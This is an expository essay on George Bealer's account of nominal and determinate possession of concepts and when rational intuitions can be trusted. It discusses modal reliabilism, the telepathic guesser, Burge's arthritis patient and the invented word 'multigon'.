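# Nominal and determinate possession of concepts, and when intuitions can be trusted

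## Words, concepts and intuitions

To possess a concept is to be able to think with it. Someone who believes, hopes or doubts that a shape is a triangle possesses the concept of being a triangle. In *A Theory of the A Priori* (1999), George Bealer distinguished a weak form of possession from a strong one. A person possesses a concept *nominally* if they have beliefs, desires or other attitudes whose content includes it, even if they misunderstand it. They possess it *determinately* if they understand it without errors or gaps. Bealer used determinate possession to address the much older question of how people can learn about number, knowledge or goodness just by thinking. His answer was that when someone who possesses a concept determinately thinks in good enough conditions, what seems true to them about it tends to be true.

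The distinction is easiest to see when someone uses a word without understanding it. Someone who listens to the financial news can repeat that bond yields rose today, and sincerely believe it, but may have no idea whether a bond's yield goes up or down when its price goes up. (It goes down, because the yield is the return measured against the price.) It is still correct to say that they believe something about yields. Conversely, a German child who has never heard the English word "triangle" may understand perfectly well the concept it expresses.

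### Concepts, propositions and properties

The German child and the English speaker share a concept, which is what a thinker grasps in thinking of something as being a certain way. A proposition is what a whole sentence expresses, and what a person believes when they believe something. "Snow is white" and its French translation express the same proposition. When a logician analyzes a proposition, concepts have roughly the place in it that predicates have in a sentence, so the proposition that snow is white contains the concept of being white.

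Philosophers disagree about what propositions and concepts are. Jerry Fodor held that propositions exist to be the objects of beliefs and desires. Bealer (1998), in *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession*, thought their primary role was in logic, as the things that are true, possible or necessary, and concluded that they do not depend on minds. On his view a concept, like a theorem, can be understood or misunderstood, whatever anyone thinks about it.

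He also drew fine distinctions between concepts. It is a truth of logic that triangles are triangles, but not that triangles are trilaterals (three-sided figures), although that is necessarily true. So these are two propositions, and being a triangle and being a trilateral are two concepts.

A property, by contrast, is a way that things are, whether or not anyone thinks of them that way, so two concepts can correspond to one property. In Bealer's example, being a triangle with three equal sides is the same property as being a triangle with three equal angles, but a pupil can think of a triangle as equal-sided before learning that its angles must also be equal. Bealer uses statements of this form, that being one thing is the same property as being another, to test whether somebody understands a concept.

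The pupil who works out the geometry without measuring anything comes to know it *a priori*, which means that the justification does not come from experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* compares two claims, that there are five apples in the bag and that 2 + 3 = 5. To have good reason to believe the first, a person must understand it and also do something such as look in the bag. For the second, on one standard account, understanding it is enough. Experience still plays a part, since people need it to acquire concepts. A priori justification can also mislead. Speakers do not count the Pope as a bachelor, although it can seem obvious that every unmarried adult man is one.

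### What Bealer means by an intuition

In ordinary English an intuition is a hunch, or a feeling one cannot explain. Bealer (1998), in *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy*, reserved the word for an episode in which something seems true to the intellect. "Seems" here refers to a conscious event that happens at a particular moment, and is not a hedge as it is in "the shop seems to be shut".

His favourite example is one of De Morgan's laws of logic, that if P and Q are not both true, then either P is false or Q is false. When people first see the law in symbols, it often seems neither true nor false to them. They think about it for a moment, perhaps with an example (if Ann and Ben did not both come, at least one of them stayed away), and then they have the intuition, which is the law's just coming to seem true.

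Belief and intuition can each occur without the other. Bealer believes many mathematical theorems because he has seen the proofs, though they do not strike him as true or as false. Similarly, he knows that 25 × 25 = 625 from calculation or a table, but has no intuition about it. He also has an intuition that he does not believe, the naive truth principle. According to this principle, putting a sentence in quotation marks and adding "is true" always produces a sentence equivalent to the original. For example, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Applied to the sentence "This sentence is not true", the principle implies that the sentence is true if and only if it is not true, and a contradiction follows by the ordinary rules of logic. Because of this problem, known as the Liar paradox, Bealer does not believe the principle. It still seems true to him, just as one line in the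 Müller-Lyer illusion still looks longer than the other to a person who has measured both and found them equal.

The paradox also shows that intuitions can be wrong, since we must reject either the naive truth principle or something equally compelling in ordinary logic. Bealer accepted this from the start, and none of his arguments relies on intuitions being infallible.

Beliefs and hunches also give way more easily than intuitions. Flattery, pressure or an appeal to authority will usually weaken a belief at least a little, but Bealer thought intuitions were far more resistant. In his example, you have a hunch that a coin is in someone's left hand, and you lose the hunch as soon as they show you the coin in their right. An intuition can persist even after you learn that it is false, as when the naive truth principle still seems true to someone who knows it isn't.

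Bealer's theory concerns only rational, or a priori, intuitions, which he distinguishes from what physicists call "physical intuition". Most people have some physical intuition: if someone digs away the ground beneath a house, it will fall. Bealer grants that this seems true, but it does not seem that the house *must* fall. It is possible, in the widest sense of the word, for a house with nothing beneath it to stay where it is, or even to rise. In a rational intuition, what seems true also seems as if it could not have been otherwise. For example, it seems necessary that if P is true, then it is not the case that P is not true.

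For the same reason, he objected to calling philosophers' imaginary cases "thought experiments". In a traditional thought experiment, such as Newton's about a rotating bucket of water in otherwise empty space, the question is what would happen if the laws of nature stayed as they are. The philosopher's case raises two quite different questions, whether the situation is possible at all and whether some concept applies to it.

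Marcus William Hunt describes two dominant views of intuitions. On one, an intuition is a belief or a disposition to believe. On the other, which is Bealer's, it is a seeming, a distinct kind of mental state. Bealer argued against the first view partly from his own experience. While writing, he was inclined to believe countless things about numbers but had no intuitions about them, because his mind was on the page. He also held that well-known experiments on faulty reasoning, by psychologists such as Peter Wason, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, had little bearing on intuitions in this narrow sense, because the experimenters had not checked whether their subjects were having any.

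### The argument in four steps

Bealer built his case over twelve years. He sketched all of it in a 1987 paper, *Philosophical Limits of Scientific Essentialism*, and then published defences of its parts one by one.

1. *Philosophers, logicians and mathematicians use intuitions as evidence.* Suppose a traveller drives past fields of what look like sheep and believes that there is a sheep in the pasture. The animals are in fact white poodles, bred to look like sheep from the road, but one real sheep happens to be hidden among them. The traveller's belief is true, and reasonable, and yet nearly everyone who hears the story has the intuition that the traveller does not *know* there is a sheep there. Philosophers treat that intuition as evidence against the old doctrine that knowledge is justified true belief. Use alone proves little, of course, because people use astrological charts as evidence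 too. So Bealer (1992), in *The Incoherence of Empiricism*, argued that anyone who refuses to count intuitions as evidence undermines their own position.

2. *Intuitions are evidence because they have a necessary tie to the truth.* Bealer had already argued in 1987 that only a tie to the truth could explain why intuitions count as evidence. The defence of a *necessary* tie, a view he named modal reliabilism, followed in two papers of 1996, one of them *On the Possibility of Philosophical Knowledge*. He did not claim that each intuition has to be true. He imagined people of suitably high intelligence, attention, memory and constancy who collect their intuitions, criticise them and build the best theory they can from the survivors. Necessarily, he held, that theory would be right about most of the intuitions that went into it.

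3. *Intuitions have that tie because of what it is to understand a concept.* Bealer announced this claim in 1996 and left the details for later. He presented a full definition of determinate possession at a conference in 1997 and published it in 1998 and 1999. The mathematician Kurt Gödel's account of mathematical intuition perhaps requires some mysterious contact with mathematical objects, and Bealer wanted nothing of that sort. Part of what it *is* to understand a concept, on his definition, is to have the potential for true intuitions about it.

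4. *So whoever determinately possesses a concept can, in good conditions, trust their intuitions about it.* This conclusion belongs to the papers of 1998 and 1999. The good conditions may lie beyond any single human being. Bealer thought it plausible that people come near them only by working together, perhaps over generations, and he left open whether they will ever come near enough. The more elementary the question, the closer an ordinary thinker already is.

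Without the self-defeat argument, a sceptic could stop at the first step. Bealer aims one version of it at followers of the American empiricist W. V. O. Quine, to whom he attributes three principles. The first is that a person's evidence consists of their experiences and observations. The second is that a theory is justified if it belongs to the simplest overall theory that explains all or most of that evidence. The third is that this simplest theory is the natural sciences, with the logic and mathematics they need. The principles contain words such as "justified" and "evidence", which do not occur in the simplest formulation of physics or biology, and Quineans themselves deny that this formulation can include definitions that would introduce them. The principles are therefore not part of the only theory that is justified under them. Bealer's remedy is to keep the second and third principles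 and amend the first, so that a person's basic evidence includes their intuitions as well as their experiences.

Bealer inferred the autonomy of philosophy from the fourth step. By this he meant that most of the central philosophical questions that can be answered at all can in principle be answered without relying substantially on the sciences. He stressed that this is a claim about what is possible, perhaps for beings with better minds than ours.

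### Three questions about determinate possession

The third and fourth steps depend on the definition of determinate possession, so we first need to know where it sets the threshold. Bealer begins with a negative description. To possess a concept determinately is to possess it at least nominally, without misunderstanding or gaps, and not merely because other people find it natural to attribute the concept to you, as they do with animals and small children. This description lists ways to fall short but does not explain what determinate possession consists in, and Bealer thought that nobody before him had given a general answer. Other philosophers had tried to state what it takes to understand one particular concept, such as "and", or one family of concepts. He wanted a definition that would apply to any concept.

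He also wanted the definition to avoid circularity, which is hard. If the only way to tell that a person fully understands "knowledge" is to check whether their intuitions about knowledge are true, then nobody can use that person's full understanding as a reason to trust those intuitions. A similar problem would arise if "good conditions" meant only conditions in which people get the right answer.

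Bealer makes only a modest claim about who meets this definition. He holds that it is possible for some thinker to determinately possess most of the central concepts of logic, mathematics and philosophy, including truth, knowledge, causation and goodness, and that it would be arbitrary to deny this. That leaves open whether any given person does, even a fluent speaker who uses the words every day and is never corrected.

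## A telepathic guesser and the case for modal reliabilism

Before Bealer could use determinate possession to explain anything, he had to say what makes something evidence. He considered whether a source counts as evidence because relying on it is useful, because its results fit together, or because a community has a settled practice of relying on it. He rejected these answers because each would admit things that are plainly not evidence. For instance, a community could have a settled, coherent and comforting practice of reading tea leaves and still learn nothing about the future from them. He concluded that a source of evidence must have some tie to the truth. This is a form of *reliabilism*, the view that what matters about a source is whether it tends to get things right.

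### Basic and nonbasic sources

Reliabilism is false as a claim about every source of evidence, because reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a source to supply evidence. Suppose a woman's neighbours have lied to her all her life, so skilfully that she could never catch them. What they tell her is nearly always false, but it is still evidence for her because she has reason to believe it. Now suppose a man is clairvoyant. Pictures of distant events come into his mind and, by some law of nature, they are always accurate. They give him no evidence, because he has never checked one and has no reason to trust them.

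Bealer responded by requiring reliability only of *basic* sources. A calculator can give evidence about arithmetic, and tree rings can give evidence about a tree's age, but only to someone who has other grounds for trusting them. Testimony is more basic than that, observation of physical objects is more basic still, and phenomenal experience (how things look, sound and feel to a person) is as basic as evidence gets. A basic source doesn't get its authority from another source, and no other source has more, so requests for further justification end there. Bealer held that there are two basic sources, phenomenal experience and intuition.

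A nonbasic source gives a person evidence if the best overall theory they could build from their basic sources would count it as reliable, even if that theory is mistaken. The woman's best theory is that her neighbours are honest, so their word is evidence for her, but the clairvoyant's best theory gives him no reason to think his pictures are reliable, so they are not evidence for him. Bealer offered this account as an idealization and was willing to replace it with another, as long as the replacement still required basic sources to be reliable.

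### The guesser

According to *contingent reliabilism*, the tie between a basic source and the truth need be no stronger than a law of nature. The tie is contingent because it would not have existed if the laws had been different. Bealer invented the telepathic guesser as a counterexample to this view.

Suppose a creature can guess whether certain extremely difficult propositions are true. Its guesses feel like those of people with blindsight, who report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but often guess correctly what is there when pressed. The propositions are necessary truths that far more intelligent beings on a distant planet have established in the ordinary way, by collecting intuitions, systematizing them and proving what follows. Whenever one of these propositions comes up, the beings telepathically make the creature guess that it is true, and by a law of nature the creature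 makes such guesses only about these truths. Nobody on the creature's planet has any idea that the superior beings exist, and nobody there will ever be able to prove these truths or even work out whether they are consistent.

So the creature's guesses are always right. Suppose it guesses that Fermat's Last Theorem is true. (The theorem implies, for example, that two positive whole cubes never add up to another cube.) The guess gives the creature no reason to believe the theorem. But if contingent reliabilism were correct, guessing would be a basic source of evidence for the creature, as authoritative as its experiences.

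A contingent reliabilist might add that a basic source must have helped a species survive *because* it was accurate. Bealer changed the example to meet this condition. In the new version, a species is born with the power to guess correctly, and this power helped its ancestors survive without any of them noticing. Guessing still gives its members no evidence.

Bealer seems right that the guesser has no evidence, but its guesses differ from ordinary intuitions in at least three ways. Their connection to the truth is contingent, the propositions do not seem true to the creature, and its guesses do not come from its understanding of them. Any of these differences could explain why it has no evidence. If the superior beings made each theorem *seem* necessarily true to the creature, it would be less obvious that it had no reason to believe the theorem. The case is therefore good evidence that reliability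 by a law of nature is not enough, but weaker evidence that what is missing is a necessary connection to the truth.

Bealer also gave an evolutionary argument against contingent reliabilism. If the reliability of our intuitions were contingent, there could be a species whose intuitions about what is possible and necessary were systematically shifted, so that most of them were false. Bealer thought the shift could leave their practical reasoning unchanged, and he claimed that this could more or less be proved for a particular shift once someone spelled it out. They would hunt, build and run away exactly as we do, so natural selection could not have favoured our ancestors over them, and it would be a mystery why our intuitions are the accurate ones. The argument assumes that evolution is the best explanation a contingent reliabilist can give. It also concerns only intuitions about possibility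 and necessity, and an unexplained coincidence counts against a theory without refuting it.

### What the necessary tie amounts to

Bealer concluded that the tie between a basic source of evidence and the truth must be necessary, so he called his reliabilism *modal*, meaning that it concerns possibility and necessity. He looked for the weakest natural tie that would count experience and intuition as basic sources and exclude everything else.

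The strongest candidate is infallibilism, the view that whatever a basic source delivers must be true. Bealer rejected it because of paradoxes such as the Liar. An infallibilist would have to deny that intuition is a basic source, and Bealer thought they would have to deny it of experience too. He then considered requiring infallibility only of thinkers in ideal conditions. That would let in the right sources, but he found a weaker tie that does so as well:

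*A source is basic if and only if there is some suitably high quality of cognitive conditions for which this holds necessarily: a theory that someone in those conditions built from the source's deliverances would be right about the truth or falsity of most of them.*

The definition mentions cognitive conditions because a tired or confused person can misjudge good evidence, and this should not count against the source.

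The word "necessarily" excludes the guesser. If we removed the superior beings, the creature's guesses would be right only by luck, however intelligent and attentive it was, and a theory built from those guesses could be wrong about most of them. The same reasoning excludes observation of physical objects, because a brilliant and attentive thinker could be hallucinating. Observation is still evidence, but nonbasic.

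The tie is also holistic, connecting the truth with the theory as a whole and not with each intuition separately. Suppose a thinker faced with the Liar paradox compares the conflicting principles with everything else that seems true, and gives up the naive truth principle. If that principle is false, the theory is right about it, even though the intuition was wrong. Read literally, the definition would even admit a source whose deliverances were mostly false, as long as a thinker could use them to build a theory that correctly identified the false ones, though it is hard to see how anyone could build such a theory from such poor materials.

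Finally, the theory has to be right only about *most* of the deliverances. Bealer wanted to leave open that some paradoxes can never be resolved, and he allowed that a gap in someone's understanding of a concept might spoil a few of their intuitions. His definition rules out only that such failures are the norm.

*A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)* (2007), a handout for a Harvard seminar, includes an objection to defining a basic source by the theory built from its deliverances. If any theory will do, the definition gives absurd results, since people can build bad theories from good evidence. If it must be the simplest theory that explains most of the deliverances, the thinker needs reasoning and intuition to find it. Intuition would then be part of the test for being a basic source before anyone had tested intuition itself. Bealer accepted something close to this, admitting that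 every argument for the reliability of intuition has to use intuitions. He did not think the circle was vicious, because in his view those who refuse to use intuitions defeat themselves.

### Does evidence require a necessary tie?

*The incoherence of empiricism* gives three arguments for that claim of self-defeat. The first is that the empiricist's own principles contain words, such as "justified", that the sciences do not supply. The second is that empiricists use their intuitions to decide what counts as an observation, a theory or an explanation, while denying that intuitions are evidence. The third compares empiricists with imaginary "visualists", who accept only what they see as evidence and ignore touch and hearing. Visualists might point out that a theory based on sight alone gives no support to touch. This kind of reasoning is a fair challenge to a political authority's pronouncements,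 because they are intuitively less basic than the evidence against them, but touch is intuitively as basic as sight. Bealer thought that intuition is also as basic as experience, and that excluding it is therefore just as arbitrary.

Even if these arguments succeed, they show only that intuitions are evidence. In *A priori knowledge and the scope of philosophy* (1996), Bealer argued that only modal reliabilism can explain why they are. He presented this material at an American Philosophical Association symposium, where William Lycan and Ernest Sosa responded. *Philosophical Studies* published the exchange, including Sosa's *Rational intuition* (1996).

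Bealer credited a critical exchange with Sosa for help with the generality problem. If we treat the attitude of *believing that there is no largest prime number* as a source of evidence in its own right, it has a perfect necessary tie to the truth, because the only proposition it ever delivers is necessarily true. But someone might hold the belief only because a hypnotist induced it, and the mere belief is not basic evidence for anything. Bealer replied that only natural attitudes, such as believing, guessing or having an intuition, are candidates for basic sources, and that believing one hand-picked truth is not a natural attitude. The reply seems right, but it depends on intuition being a natural attitude too, which is one reason Bealer took such care to distinguish intuition from belief.

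Bealer's claim that modal reliabilism is the *only* explanation is harder to defend, because he must rule out every alternative. Lycan had defended a theory of the kind Bealer rejected, on which a belief is justified by contributing to the explanatory coherence of everything the person believes. Bealer's general reply to such theories was that they count as evidence things that clearly are not, and in his 1996 and 1999 papers he mostly assumed this point.

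In later work Sosa developed an alternative that does involve truth. He described an intuition as an attraction to accept a proposition just from considering it. He allowed that errors and biases can produce such attractions, but held that they justify a belief when they come from a competence, an ability to tell true from false among propositions the person understands. This would explain why the telepathic guesses are not evidence, since they do not come from the creature's own ability. If the competence is contingent, Bealer could bring back the species with shifted intuitions and ask why we have the competence and they do not. But if understanding a proposition requires at least some of the competence, Sosa's explanation is close to Bealer's.

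In *Intuition, Thought Experiments, and the A Priori*, Albert Casullo criticized an earlier step, where Bealer separates rational intuitions from physical ones by whether what seems true also seems necessary. Casullo objected that how an intuition seems to someone does not reveal what produced it. Past experience may help produce the verdict that the traveller who passes the disguised poodles does not know there is a sheep in the pasture, and if it does, the verdict is not a priori. Casullo thought defenders of a priori knowledge should turn to empirical research for help.

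Bealer thought nobody could test the link between intuition and truth empirically, because it holds in conditions that humans may never reach. This does not answer Casullo, who asked where intuitions come from, which psychologists can study in ordinary people. Casullo's objection is stronger against the claim that intuitions are a priori than against the claim that they are linked to the truth.

Casullo also raised a dilemma for the idea that what we rationally intuit seems necessary. If the intuition that 2 + 1 = 3 is evidence that this is *necessarily* true, then mathematicians must learn that such propositions are necessary before they can learn that they are true. But many mathematicians know truths without knowing whether they are necessary. If the intuition is evidence only that 2 + 1 = 3 is true, then knowing that it is necessary would take a further intuition, in which its necessity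 seems necessary, and Casullo saw no reason to think that people have such intuitions. Bealer had already suggested a way out, without committing himself to it. Perhaps an intuited proposition seems both true and necessary, so that one intuition could be evidence for both. A mathematician might have the intuition without forming a belief about necessity, just as Bealer has an intuition of the naive truth principle without believing it.

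Bealer gave more weight to intuitions about particular cases than to intuitions about theories. Casullo noted that if this is true everywhere, we know even that nothing can be red and green all over only by inferring it from cases, whereas most defenders of a priori knowledge think we can see it directly. Bealer did appeal to intuitions about general laws of logic, so he must have given such intuitions some weight, but he did not say how much.

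Casullo's most serious objection concerns the comparison with the visualists. Suppose a population has the intuition that its political authority is as basic a source of evidence as experience. By Bealer's own rule, nobody in that population can use other sources to challenge the authority. Those who have the intuition will accept the authority, those who lack it will reject it, and neither group can show by the standard procedure that the other is wrong. Casullo called this the Stalemate Problem. Bealer had raised the same difficulty for empiricists, who, like the visualists, might use their own standards to defend those standards.

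Bealer would have to reply that anyone whose cognitive conditions are good enough must share the core of our procedure for justifying beliefs. If so, people who find the authority basic are either thinking badly or failing to understand what evidence is. But he acknowledged that this claim follows from his theory of concept possession and could persuade people only late in the argument. Using it to support the theory would be circular.

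According to modal reliabilism, intuitions have a necessary tie to the truth, but the theory does not explain why what seems true to a person who is only thinking should have such a tie. Bealer did not think that people need an explanation before they may trust their intuitions. Our ancestors could not explain how observation is connected to the truth, and that gave them no reason to stop trusting their eyes. Still, a good deal depends on the explanation, which comes later in the argument. It would also have to yield the right tie, and *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)* raises the worry that the explanation based on understanding concepts might yield a different one.

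## A patient with arthritis in his thigh and nominal possession

Bealer's main example of someone who has a concept without understanding it comes from Tyler Burge's *Individualism and the mental* (1979), a paper about how much our thoughts depend on our society.

### The patient and his double

Burge tells the story in three stages. In the first, a man has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, most of them true. He thinks he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have arthritis than liver cancer. He also thinks it has spread to his thigh. When he tells his doctor about this fear, the doctor replies that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, which the man could have learned from any dictionary. The man is surprised, but he gives up his belief and asks what else might be wrong with his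 thigh.

In the second stage we imagine the same man in a different community. Until he speaks to the doctor, everything that happens to his body is the same. He has the same diseases and pains, and he hears and says the same sounds in the same order. The only difference is that the doctors, dictionary-writers and well-informed laypeople around him apply "arthritis" to inflamed joints and to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. We can call this man the patient's double.

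In the third stage, Burge argues that the double has no beliefs about arthritis. Neither his word "arthritis" nor any other word he uses means arthritis, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. So when he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief from the patient's. Since the two men are the same inside, Burge concludes that the difference comes from the people around them. This is a form of *anti-individualism*, the view that what a person thinks depends partly on things outside that person.

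Bealer mostly needs the first stage. If the patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, then in some sense he has the concept of arthritis, although he is wrong about where arthritis can occur. The other two stages help to explain how this is possible. The patient's community determines which illness his beliefs are about, even where his own understanding would lead him to a different one. Bealer builds this into his theory by holding that two thinkers are in the same epistemic situation only if their whole populations are, so he does not count the patient and the double as being in the same situation.

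### Errors, gaps and other people's descriptions

Bealer's definition of nominal possession requires only that a person have natural attitudes, such as belief or desire, whose content includes the concept. He says such a person possesses the concept "at least" nominally, because people who fully understand it also meet this condition.

The patient meets the condition many times over. So does a person in another of Burge's cases, who has beliefs about contracts but does not know whether a contract must be in writing. (Usually it need not be, since someone typically accepts an offer by showing that they agree to its terms, according to the American legal summary quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law*.) Bealer calls errors like the patient's *misunderstanding* and gaps like the one about contracts *incomplete understanding*, or "don't knows".

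Errors and gaps have different effects on intuitions. If we ask the patient, before he sees the doctor, whether somebody could have arthritis in the thigh, it may well seem to him that they could, which is a mistake he has to unlearn. If we ask the other person whether two people could make a contract by shaking hands, neither answer seems true, and that person only has to learn which is right.

Bealer extends these terms from concepts to propositions. He says a person understands a proposition only if they understand the concepts in its content. So the patient does not fully understand any proposition about arthritis, including that he has had it for years, even though this is true and he may have excellent reasons to believe it.

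People can have beliefs with these defects because they defer to experts. Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, could not tell a beech from an elm. He could still wonder whether a tree was an elm, because he shared the word with a community in which other people could tell the difference. Bealer thinks that someone in this position certainly does not possess the two concepts determinately. Without relying on experts, they could not begin to do the science of beeches and elms.

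A third way of falling short arises when we attribute beliefs to animals, small children and members of other cultures, as we commonly do, using concepts that are important in our own lives. We might say that a dog at the window believes its owner is coming home, though ownership is a matter of law and property, about which the dog is neither mistaken nor undecided. In saying this, we are following the usual practice of explaining what animals do. It does not commit us to the claim that a state inside the dog has this content and causes its behaviour.

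In 1998 Bealer wrote that under this practice we would count such descriptions as correct, and in 1999 he wrote "appropriate" instead. He did not want to settle whether the dog really has the belief. Some philosophers hold that our habits of attribution reveal what belief is, and Bealer designed his theory to be compatible with their view without assuming it.

Bealer's negative description of determinate possession excludes errors and gaps in understanding, mere attribution, and possession "in any other weak such way". He left the last clause open on purpose because he thought other weak ways might naturally belong with these.

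The open clause is a reasonable precaution, but it makes the definition hard to apply to a new case. We would have to know whether the new way of having a concept was weak, and "weak" here most obviously means "short of full understanding", which the definition is supposed to explain. The 1999 version drops the word and ends with "in any other such manner", so we would have to judge whether the new way is similar enough to the three on the list.

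The part of the definition that looks clear also raises a difficulty, because not every false belief about arthritis is a misunderstanding of the concept. A rheumatologist who has the wrong theory of what causes arthritis may understand the concept perfectly well. Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, compares two speakers. One applies the word "sofa" to overstuffed armchairs as well as to sofas, and Sawyer thinks this speaker has an incomplete grasp of the concept. The other, whom she takes from a later paper of Burge's, picks out sofas reliably and knows the usual truisms about them, but begins to suspect that they are really works of art or religious objects and proposes sensible tests of his idea. Sawyer thinks that he grasps the concept fully and has a false theory about sofas.

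Her rule of thumb is that grasping a concept means applying it correctly, which people can do without being able to explain it correctly. The rule is plausible for the two speakers, but Bealer could not adopt it as a general definition, because a person may have applied a concept correctly to everything they have met so far and still be wrong about a kind of case that has never come up. This is partly why he went on to look for a positive definition in terms of the intuitions a person could have.

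### Using a word and understanding its concept

Bealer says that when people ordinarily speak of "understanding a concept", they usually mean understanding in his full sense. Nominal possession requires attitudes, and its definition does not mention words, so it is not the same as using a word competently without quite understanding it. A person with either kind of possession can be competent or incompetent with the word.

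If Burge's patient had never had any pain in his thigh, he might have talked about his arthritis for the rest of his life without anyone correcting him. He would have been as competent with the word as most of his friends, but he would still have possessed the concept only nominally, because he would have given the wrong answer if anyone had asked him whether arthritis can occur in the thigh. Similarly, a person who has only dealt with written contracts may discuss them every day without revealing that they don't know whether a spoken one is binding.

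People can also understand a concept perfectly and use the word badly. A French accountant who is new to English may say that a company's "benefits" fell last year, because *bénéfice* is the French for profit. She has the wrong word, but she understands the concept of profit as well as any English accountant. The German child who understands what a triangle is but has never heard the word "triangle" is a simpler case.

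The speaker who calls armchairs sofas misuses the word and has only an incomplete grasp of the concept, as does the patient on the day he reports his fear. The dog has no words, and if it possesses the concept of an owner at all, it does so only because of how we describe it. Someone can even pronounce a word perfectly without possessing its concept in any sense. A singer might learn the sounds of a Latin mass by heart, and if she has never come across the idea of mercy elsewhere, she has no beliefs or wishes whose content includes that concept.

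These combinations matter because the usual evidence that someone understands a concept is that they talk normally. If the pain-free patient is possible, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who misunderstands a concept can talk normally as long as their mistake doesn't come up.

### Does the patient have the concept at all?

The patient is an example of nominal possession only if he has beliefs about arthritis, and some philosophers deny that he does. They say that he has a concept of his own, which applies to an illness, sometimes called *tharthritis*, that can affect thighs as well as joints. He may well be right that he has tharthritis in his thigh, and his mistake is to think that English speakers call this illness "arthritis". The patient and his double would then believe the same thing about their thighs, regardless of how their communities use the word.

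Tim Crane is one of the philosophers associated with this objection (*All The Difference in the World*, 1991). Donald Davidson, another critic, remarked that one of Burge's examples fit him. He had long believed that only calcium deposits could cause arthritis, and did not know that gout counted as a kind of arthritis. When a doctor told him, wrongly, that he had gout, he believed that he had gout but not that he had arthritis. In general, Davidson thought we should not interpret speakers as we would other people unless they intend us to.

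Sometimes it is obviously right to reinterpret what a person says. Someone who says they drank two glasses of paella with lunch has mixed up "paella" and "sangria", and does not have a strange belief about rice. If we point this out, they will say they meant sangria, and they will still believe they had two glasses of it.

The patient reacts differently, and this is the best reason to accept Burge's description of him. If he had meant tharthritis all along, learning that arthritis occurs only in joints would have given him no reason to change his mind about his thigh. He could have said that he was using the word more broadly and still feared the same illness had spread. Instead he accepts that he was wrong and asks what the trouble is. *Individualism and Interpretation* makes a similar point within Davidson's framework. Even if a speaker's intentions decide what their words mean, many speakers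 intend to be interpreted as others would be, and the patient plausibly intended to mean by "arthritis" what his doctor meant. He need not have put this intention into words.

Burge also argued against various ways of reinterpreting the patient. Sawyer describes a problem they share. Nearly everyone would apply a word slightly differently from their neighbours in some unusual case. If each such difference gave a person a new concept, hardly any two people would have the same beliefs, and we would have to restate even simple generalizations about why people who believe they have arthritis go to the doctor.

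Sawyer adds that Burge never offered the case as a proof. There are consistent ways to describe the patient that leave his community out, and the question is whether their drawbacks are acceptable. Bealer lists the arthritis example among the cases in which philosophers rely on intuitions about whether a concept applies. Here the concept is belief, so those who disagree about the patient disagree about when somebody has a belief. Burge's description seems better for a patient who defers to his doctor. It would be much less convincing for someone who insisted, after hearing the dictionary definition, that he had always meant something wider.

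In 2001 the Swedish philosopher Åsa Wikforss made a different objection, which Sawyer set out to answer. Wikforss was willing to grant that the patient has the ordinary concept of arthritis, but she denied that he must be misunderstanding it. Experts can be wrong about what an illness is, and the imagined community might be our own in the future, after researchers discover that arthritis also affects ligaments. The two communities would then share a concept and disagree about medicine.

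Sawyer replied that Burge stipulates that the doctor is right. People inside the story may be unable to tell whether the patient has a false belief or the experts have a false theory, but the person telling the story can decide. This establishes that the patient's belief is false, but a false belief need not be a misunderstanding, as the man with the odd theory about sofas shows. To show that the patient misunderstands the concept, Sawyer has to treat him like the speaker who calls armchairs sofas, as someone who applies the concept to the wrong things. She also argues that Burge's larger conclusion doesn't depend on misunderstanding, because the man with the odd theory would have had different beliefs in a community where the objects that look like sofas were works of art. That argument may save Burge's view of the mind, but Bealer still needs there to be people who misunderstand their concepts.

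### What Bealer could give up

Bealer says that readers who doubt there is such a weak sense of possessing a concept may treat his definition as stipulating a technical term, without harm to his larger project. This is a good answer to someone who thinks it is odd English to say that the patient "has" the concept of arthritis. It does not help against someone who thinks the patient has no beliefs about arthritis, because stipulating what a phrase means does not settle what the patient believes.

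Bealer could give up this example without much loss, because he builds his positive definition from others, beginning with thinkers who work alone and have no experts to defer to. The objection would matter more if it applied to every case, so that anyone who seemed to misunderstand a concept in fact perfectly understood a different one. People's intuitions could still be reliable, but only about their own concepts. The patient and the doctor would not be contradicting each other about thighs, and two philosophers who disagreed about whether the traveller knows there is a sheep in the pasture might not be contradicting each other either. Intuitions could then hardly serve as evidence in a debate about what knowledge is.

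Gaps in understanding are harder to explain away than errors. Suppose the person who is unsure about contracts has agreed over the phone to sell a car and now wants to know whether the deal is binding. They would ask a lawyer, because the question has an answer. If their concept of a contract were a private one that left the question open, there would be nothing for them to find out.

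## The invented word "multigon" and the definition of determinate possession

Burge's patient and the person who is unsure about contracts both depend on experts, who know better than they do what their words apply to. To find out what full understanding consists in, Bealer starts with someone who has no such experts. A woman begins to use a word of her own, "multigon", in her private journal. She never defines it. She applies it to various closed figures with several sides, such as pentagons, octagons and chiliagons (which have a thousand sides). By chance, the question of whether triangles or rectangles are multigons has never come up, so she has neither applied the word to them nor refused to. Bealer asks us to suppose that the word expresses a definite concept and that she possesses it determinately.

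One day she wonders whether a triangle or a rectangle could be a multigon. She is intelligent, attentive and free from distraction, and she understands the question. Two properties fit everything she has written so far. The wide one is being a closed plane figure with straight sides, and the narrow one is being such a figure with five or more sides. (Bealer's desk dictionary listed both as meanings of "polygon".) Suppose being a multigon is one of these properties. Bealer held that it will seem to her that a triangle can be a multigon if and only if being a multigon is the wide property, and that it will seem to her that a triangle cannot be a multigon if and only if being a multigon is the narrow one.

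If this failed, he thought, we would have to say either that she does not possess a determinate concept or that she is not thinking normally. If she were thinking perfectly well and still had no intuition either way, her word would not express any concept determinately. If it seemed to her that no triangle can be a multigon, but on seeing a triangle she came to believe that it is one, there would have to be something wrong with her thinking.

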